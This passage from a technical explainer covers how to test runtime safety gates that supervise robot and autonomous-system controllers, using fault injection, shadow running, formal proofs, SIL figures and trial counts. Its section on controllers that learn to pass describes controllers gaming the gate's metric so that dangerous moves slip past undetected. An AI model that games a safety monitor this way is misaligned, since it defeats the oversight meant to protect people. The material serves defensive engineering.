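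A large mistake usually changes the refusal rate. The centimetre error eliminates almost all refusals, while the opposite error stops the robot almost everywhere. A small mistake may not show up until an accident. Engineers should test both sides of the threshold after every change, for example by checking that the gate refuses at 0.94 m and permits at 0.96 m. They should run these tests on the robot itself, because its settings may differ from those on the test computer. The gate can also record the threshold with each decision, so that anyone reading the log later can spot a wrong setting.

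### Parts shared with the controller

A gate can fail at the same time as the controller it supervises if the two share a part. The shared part is often hardware, but *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* also lists data and development tools as possible common causes of failure. Engineers also have to analyse whether one module can take processing time, memory or network capacity from another.

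If the gate shares a processor with the planner, it can be slowest when it matters most. In a crowded aisle, the planner has more paths to evaluate and may leave too little processing time for the gate. Suppose the gate is late in 0.1% of all cycles, and all the late cycles occur in crowded aisles, which make up 1% of cycles. The gate is then late in 10% of crowded-aisle cycles. Reserving processing time for the gate helps, and giving it a separate processor removes the competition.

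A brief power loss can restart both the planner's computer and the gate's. If the planner is ready after 5 s and the gate after 20 s, the robot could drive for 15 s without protection, unless its motors need a permit from the gate to run.

A shared estimator is harder to detect because the gate can seem to work in tests. Suppose a competent planner drives toward an obstacle only when the estimate of the robot's position is wrong. A gate that uses the same estimate will permit every one of those moves, but it might refuse every unsafe move in a test that combines bad commands with correct estimates. The gate therefore needs its own source of information, such as a simple laser scanner that measures the distance ahead without using the map. The traffic-light verifier that ran on the computer it was checking had a similar weakness.

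### Controllers that learn to pass

Engineers may train a controller with a penalty for each action the gate refuses, or adjust it by hand until its actions pass. The safety metric can then improve while the hazard remains.

Gao and colleagues point out that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp. If a gate lets a robot lift a glass as soon as its gripper has closed, and training rewards the robot for passing the gate quickly, the robot may learn to pinch the rim. A pinch passes the gate as easily as a firm grip, but the robot is more likely to drop the glass.

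Part of the improvement is an illusion even if nobody intends to exploit the metric. Suppose engineers compare many versions of a controller by their safety scores. A version scores m points above the average, partly because it is safer and partly because of measurement error. If true safety and error are independent and both follow a Gaussian distribution, the expected real improvement is

m·σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₑ²)

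where σₛ is the standard deviation of true safety among the versions and σₑ is that of the error. When the two are equal, only half of the measured improvement is real. When the error varies twice as much as true safety, only a fifth is. Trying more versions produces higher scores, but the same share of each gain is error.

Training can also shift a controller toward dangerous actions that the gate fails to detect. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 moves, of which 100 are dangerous, and the gate refuses 95 of those. After training, 45 of 1,000 moves are dangerous, but 40 of them approach obstacles from an angle that the sensor covers badly, and the gate misses all 40. The number of dangerous moves that get through has risen from 5 to 40, even though refusals have fallen from 95 to 5, which could be mistaken for a large improvement in safety.

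The claim that a gate needs no assumptions about the controller holds if the gate's metric has an error bound that covers every situation the controller could create. A gate that relies on an error rate from past use has no such bound, so replacing or retraining the controller can make the rate wrong.

The best way to detect the problem is to measure harm independently of the gate. For example, a bumper can count the robot's contacts with obstacles. If refusals fall by 95% but contacts do not, the controller has probably learned to satisfy the metric without becoming safer. Engineers should keep the bumper data out of training, or the controller may learn to avoid triggering the bumper rather than to avoid the obstacles. The ASTM standard also advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good controller design. Another weakness of learned safety scores is that the text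 a model reads while judging an action can influence its score.

### Testing a gate that rarely acts

A proof test checks whether a safety device still works by making it act. Suppose a gate develops dangerous faults at a constant rate λ, nothing reveals them between tests, and each test finds and repairs every fault. At a time t after a test, the chance that the gate has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, where T is the interval between tests. Its average is therefore

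λT/2

The gate's average probability of failure on demand is the chance that it will be broken when a hazard occurs, assuming the hazard is equally likely at any time.

If a gate develops dangerous undetected faults at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour and is tested yearly, the average probability that it fails when needed is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088, or almost 1 in 100. Monthly tests, 730 hours apart, reduce this to 0.0007. With no test for ten years, the average would be about 0.08.

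IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, divides these probabilities into safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses a different measure for devices that have to act frequently or all the time:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
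| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Yearly tests put the gate in the range for SIL 2, and monthly tests put it in the range for SIL 3. These figures apply only if the gate is rarely needed. If a robot meets hazards every few minutes, the next hazard will probably arrive long before the next monthly test. The SIL then depends on the failure rate per hour, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour is only in the range for SIL 1.

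The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. If the gate has a failure probability of 0.0088 and the brakes add 0.002, the total is 0.0108, which lowers the system from SIL 2 to SIL 1. A low failure rate is not enough to reach a level, because the standard also has requirements for how engineers design and check the system. A proof test would not have revealed MCAS's repeated commands as a fault, since the software was working as designed.

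Many tests exercise only part of the chain. Plant operators can test a shutdown valve by closing it partway, which shows that it moves without stopping the plant but not that it closes completely. If such a test finds a fraction C of faults, the average probability of failure is

C·λ·T_partial/2 + (1 − C)·λ·T_full/2

where T_partial and T_full are the intervals between partial and full tests. If monthly partial tests find 70% of faults and yearly full tests find the rest, the result is 0.0031, which is about a third of the figure for yearly full tests alone but more than four times the figure for monthly ones.

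Sending a robot's gate software a false distance reading of 0.2 m every minute checks whether it still blocks the action, but not whether the sensor can detect an object or the brakes can stop the robot. Placing a real obstacle in the robot's path tests the sensor, software and brakes together, but takes more time.

Testing can also leave the system unprotected. If a monthly test disables the gate for an hour while the robot keeps working, the gate is off for 1/730 of the time, or 0.0014, which is twice the average probability of failure that the monthly tests are supposed to achieve. The robot should therefore stop during the test, or a second gate should take over.

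### How many trials are enough

A gate whose parts all work can still miss a hazard. Engineers estimate how often this happens by presenting it with actions that it should refuse. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a gate misses hazards at a rate of p, the chance that it misses none in n independent hazardous trials is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a miss rate of p or more with 95% confidence, engineers need enough trials without a miss to bring this chance down to 5%, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). For small p, this is close to 3/p, known as the rule of three, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 hazardous trials without a miss. If the gate misses once, the same claim requires about 4,700 trials in total, with no further misses.

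Only hazardous trials count, so if 1 in 1,000 of a robot's ordinary actions is hazardous, collecting 3,000 hazardous trials takes about three million actions. Engineers therefore create most of the hazards on purpose, in simulation or on a test site.

The result also depends on whether the trials resemble real use. Suppose 10% of real hazards occur in dark aisles, but every trial is run in good light. The gate could pass all 3,000 trials and still miss every hazard in the dark, a miss rate of 10% in real use. Repeating one trial 3,000 times with the same pallet at the same angle adds little evidence, because a gate that refuses once will probably refuse every time.

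Engineers who repair the gate after finding a miss need to test it in new trials. Otherwise, they may only show that it now handles the cases they repaired it for.

Trials and proof tests measure different risks. Suppose trials show that a working gate misses 1 in 1,000 hazards, and that with yearly proof tests the gate has a 0.0088 chance of being broken. It would fail to stop about 1 in 100 hazards, mostly because it is broken. Monthly proof tests would reduce this to about 1 in 600, while a perfect detector with yearly tests would reduce it only to about 1 in 114.

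### Fault injection, shadow running and formal proof

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose and observing what the system does. Engineers can cut the gate's power, freeze a sensor reading, fill the processor with other work or delay the network. For the 737 MAX, they could have added a 21-degree error to one sensor in a flight simulator and let MCAS activate repeatedly, along with every warning the error would cause. A test with a single activation and no other warnings would have been much easier for the pilots.

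Fault injection cannot find faults that nobody thinks to inject, and it doesn't show how often any fault will occur in use. It also takes time to set up on real hardware. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a neural network that points a small satellite. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight that added the attitude-control hardware, but had not yet injected faults such as broken sensors.

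Even so, the tests with the processor exposed an error in how the pointing commands were calculated before launch. A few realistic tests can be very good at finding mistakes like this, but they give little information about failure rates. Eight trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 31%.

In shadow running, the gate receives real data and records what it would decide, but cannot block anything. A human or an existing safety system remains responsible for safety. Because the actions go ahead, engineers can check whether the ones the gate would have refused were dangerous, which they cannot do once the gate can block actions. Shadow running is therefore a good way to measure false refusals and response times before release.

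Hobbs and colleagues tried something similar in their satellite project, using a monitor that predicts how well the neural network will perform. On data from the flight, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 s, almost six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 s. This is promising, but one event is not enough to estimate how often the monitor would miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

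Shadow running cannot show whether a refusal would stop the motors or whether the fallback would work. It also cannot show how the controller would behave after a refusal, because the controller never receives one. Hazards are rare in ordinary use, so even a long period of shadow running may contain too few to estimate the miss rate.

A formal proof can cover every case that its model allows, including cases that nobody would think to test. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to verify a Simplex switch whose untrusted controller can be a neural network. For each system, engineers have to prove three things:

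1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition for using the untrusted controller or a handover condition holds.
2. From any safe state, the untrusted controller keeps the system safe until the next check. At that point, the monitor's condition or the handover condition holds.
3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

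In one example, a drone follows another and has to keep a minimum distance. While working on the proof, the researchers found that the time between checks could be at most (V_max − V_min)/A, where V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest speeds and A is the braking deceleration. For speeds between 6 and 10 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², the limit is 2 s. Simulations with more frequent checks might never have revealed this limit.

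The same example shows how a mistake can arise outside the proof. With checks 0.5 s apart, the switching rule printed in the paper lets the following drone continue until it is 3.75 m from the minimum distance. But the drone would need 6 m, because it could close 2 m before the next check and another 4 m while braking. This may only be a slip in the write-up, but a programmer who copied the printed formula would build an unsafe gate. Engineers therefore have to check that the installed software matches what they proved.

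A proof also doesn't cover anything its model leaves out, such as a miscalibrated sensor or a second connection to the motors. Engineers could have proved that MCAS followed its original specification, because that specification included the repeated nose-down commands.

The table compares how well the three methods find each kind of failure:

| Failure | Fault injection | Shadow running | Formal proof |
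|---|---|---|---|
| Path around the gate | If engineers try that path | If ordinary work uses it | If the model includes it |
| Crashed gate that lets commands through | Yes | Finds the crash, but not its effect on the motors | If the model includes crashes |
| Wrong input | For the errors that engineers inject | If the error occurs and another measurement exposes it | No, if the proof assumes correct input |
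| Wrong threshold | With tests on both sides of the correct value | If it changes the refusal rate noticeably | If the proof uses the installed value |
| Shared processor, power or estimator | If engineers disturb the shared part | May find overloads, but rarely power faults | If the model includes the shared part |
| Controller trained against the metric | Rarely | With an independent measure of harm | No, if the proof assumes an accurate metric |

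The methods work best in combination. A proof can establish the switching logic and the longest safe interval between checks, fault injection can test whether the real machine meets the proof's assumptions when parts fail, and shadow running can test the gate under the conditions of the actual site. If a controller has learned to satisfy the metric, these methods are not enough without an independent record of harm, so operators need to keep collecting that record after the gate goes into service.
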